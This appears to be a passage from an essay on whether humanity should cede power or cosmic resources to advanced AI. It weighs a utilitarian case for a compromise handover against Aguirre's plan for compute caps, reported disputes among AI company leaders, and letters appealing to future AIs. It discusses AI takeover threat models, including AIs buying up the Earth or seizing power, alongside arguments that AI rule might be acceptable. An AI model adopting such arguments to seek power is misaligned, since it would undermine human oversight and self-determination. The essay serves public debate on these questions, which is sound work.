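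The impartial judge would have no reason to accept if AIs used resources no better than humans do, because the total would be 100 whatever the shares. She might also dislike what humans did with their part. If they filled it with miserable farm animals, making it worth −200, the total would fall to 790, which is still far better than 100. Bentham's Bulldog accepts serious moral error close to home in exchange for good values elsewhere. Someone who thinks that no bargain can make cruelty acceptable would still refuse.

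A human-centred judge might refuse because she hoped human descendants would settle the galaxy. She would then value each unit about equally, so a 1% share would be worth about 1 point to her rather than 95. She might also find what the AIs did far away intolerable. Bentham's Bulldog admits that most people might be horrified if the best use of space turned out to be vast numbers of lives barely worth living.

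### The man in the forest

A story that circulated in 2026 helps explain why some people distrust all such offers. A man is walking in a forest when a stranger offers to replace it with plastic plants and drones, which would be greener and provide more birds. The man says he likes real plants. When the stranger asks why, he mentions the smell, the insects, and the sound of the wind in the leaves. The stranger promises him plastic with more of each, and accuses him of depriving future generations out of backwardness.

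The man cannot list everything he values about the forest. If the stranger increases only what is on the list, other good things may disappear without anyone choosing to lose them. The same could happen with love or happiness. People who say complexity is what really matters have a similar problem, because on one standard definition nothing is more complex than random noise.

This does not apply directly to Bentham's Bulldog, whose AIs would think about what matters instead of maximising something a human wrote down. But he imagines that a compromise world might use space to create as many happy digital minds as possible, which sounds quite like the plastic forest.

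Some readers objected that plastic makes the story too easy. One described a much better forest, with redwood-sized trees that grew their own handholds, peaches to pick, fireflies to light the paths, no mosquitoes, and wolves that never attacked anybody. Loggers have felled nearly all the old redwoods on the American West Coast, and an invasive fungus has almost wiped out the American chestnut, so the forests people now want to protect are often poor replacements themselves. This seems right, since a man who refused every possible improvement to his forest would be hard to understand. But even this reader wanted the improved forest only to exist somewhere, not to replace all the others, which is very close to the compromise over the universe.

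The story's moral is that people may defend themselves and their descendants without proving that their existence is the best use of the atoms. A widower may likewise keep his large house from a family who would enjoy it more, but only because he owns it. It is hard to see how humanity could own galaxies that nobody has visited, so this right protects a claim to the rest of the universe much less well than it protects our hold on the Earth, which Bentham's Bulldog would leave us anyway.

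Readers also replied that AIs could claim the same right. A rule against taking what belongs to others would forbid AIs to seize the Earth, but not to buy it. If they earned more than people did, they could gradually buy farms, newspapers and power stations until they owned nearly everything. To prevent that, people would need laws against selling certain things, like the existing laws against selling votes.

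Another reader wanted to go on living but felt no closer to humans 10,000 years from now than to the AIs of that time. A right to defend one's line is of little interest to someone who feels this way.

### Keeping AI as a tool

All of this assumes that people must give up power to get the benefits of advanced AI. Brad Carson, a former US congressman, disagrees. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) begins with him exclaiming that he wants AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Another version of the report, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, places this at an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors that Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

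In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) gives a detailed plan for keeping AI a tool. He says the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. He would forbid the combination and encourage tools that lack at least one of the three. Such tools can be very powerful. One example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 did.

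Governments would enforce the ban mainly by limiting computation. In Aguirre's example, no company could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model, or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Only a few manufacturers make the specialised chips, so they could build in the controls, and an international agency could check them as inspectors now check nuclear sites.

Aguirre doubts that people could control a mind far beyond their own, even if researchers solved the technical problem of alignment. He expects that people would give such a mind power or that it would take power itself. He concedes that without such minds the cures for many diseases would come later, and he calls this a real loss. But if people wait until they know how to build superintelligence safely, he says, almost everyone will still get the benefits. Barnett would reply that "almost everyone" leaves out the people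 who die in the meantime.

Aguirre and Bentham's Bulldog disagree less than their titles suggest. Aguirre accepts that humanity as a whole might one day choose to build AIs that are more like wise benefactors than tools, and Bentham's Bulldog wants to wait for evidence that the AIs are safe. But they fear different mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog worries that if people block a handover now, it may never happen. He asks why it should be safer for humans to hold power and perhaps pass it to AIs than for AIs to hold power and perhaps pass it back. One answer is that human governments have given up power after losing elections, while nobody has seen a superintelligent AI give up power.

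People could instead become wise enough to make the decisions themselves. In November 2025, Faggella released an interview with Joe Carlsmith, who works on AI alignment and the foundations of value. In Faggella's summary, Carlsmith sees the worthy successor as a wiser civilisation rather than a single entity, with AI as a set of tools that help us think more clearly and do better philosophy.

This would provide much of the reflection that Bentham's Bulldog wants without a transfer of power. He would expect it to fail, because people seldom act on moral conclusions they dislike and might not improve quickly enough. That is a serious worry if only the result matters. If factory farms closed because an AI had ordered it, the pigs would be just as well off as if people had decided that the farms were cruel. But people who had reached that conclusion themselves would be less likely to need an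 order the next time.

### Would you still want a vote?

In November 2026, the heads of the AI companies began to argue in public about handing over decisions to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that other companies' leaders were criticising a view they associated with Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Mills's unnamed sources said that some employees linked to Amodei had come to agree that humans will and should hand over authority safely, and should not fight to keep it.

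This is not strong evidence of Anthropic's plans. The company denied it, and its rivals gain if the public believes it. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* mentions an Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit and described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", but the slide is several years old and does not show what the company intends now.

Amodei called the claim absurd. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* also quotes the post, in which he says people have defended autocracy since ancient times by arguing that it makes better or faster decisions. He doubts that it does, but thinks we should not give up legitimacy or self-determination even if it did. He makes the same argument against government by AI.

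Amodei and Bentham's Bulldog disagree here. Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only because of the decisions it leads to. Anyone who would still want a vote under a ruler who was never wrong about what would make people's lives go well agrees with Amodei, at least to some extent. Many people probably would want one, just as a woman might object to her parents choosing her husband even if they chose very well.

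Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern and letting it do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He often favours letting AI do such jobs, though he thinks we may want limits on AI that builds its own successors. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) observes that the industry is finding it increasingly hard to separate governing from doing particular jobs. If an AI drafts every version of the budget, predicts what each would do and writes the minister's speech, the minister still governs in law but may have little left to do except sign the budget.

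Other executives also say they oppose a handover. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, as saying that the industry should build technology that gives all humans more agency, and that this probably means departing from its default path. thezvi doubts that any of the companies knows how to do this. He thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence, is either worse than a handover or too unstable to last. If he is right, Aguirre's proposal is more realistic than it sounds, because companies that reject both a handover and a halt have no good alternative.

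Amodei's principle that legitimacy matters more than efficiency also seems to apply to his own company's decision to build powerful AI. Obsolete argues that a truly democratic process would start by asking whether to build such a powerful technology. Anthropic helped consult about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide Claude, but the company decided what to do with the answers. Amodei has said that a group of democratic governments might eventually share in overseeing the technology, though he expects this to take years.

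### Letters to future AIs

If people lose control, they may only be able to ask for mercy. Miller and others in 2023, and Chakrabarti in 2025, wrote appeals asking future AIs to spare humanity. These appeals sound desperate, but they take little effort to write, and future AIs may well read them, since AIs learn from human writing.

Suppose that, regardless of what anyone wrote, half of all possible superintelligent AIs would spare us and 45% would kill us, while the other 5% could be persuaded to do either. A letter that persuaded a fifth of that 5% to spare us would raise our chance of survival by one percentage point, which is a very large effect for an afternoon's work.

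It is hard to find a reason that would move an AI that did not already care about us. An AI with a whole galaxy would lose almost nothing by leaving us the Earth, but that is not by itself a reason to do so. A man who cares nothing for ants will not walk around an anthill, even if it would take only two extra steps.

A letter might therefore do the most good with an AI that meant well. If Shiller's argument had convinced it that arranging a gentle end to humanity was the decent thing to do, it would at least learn from the letter that some of the people concerned had said no.
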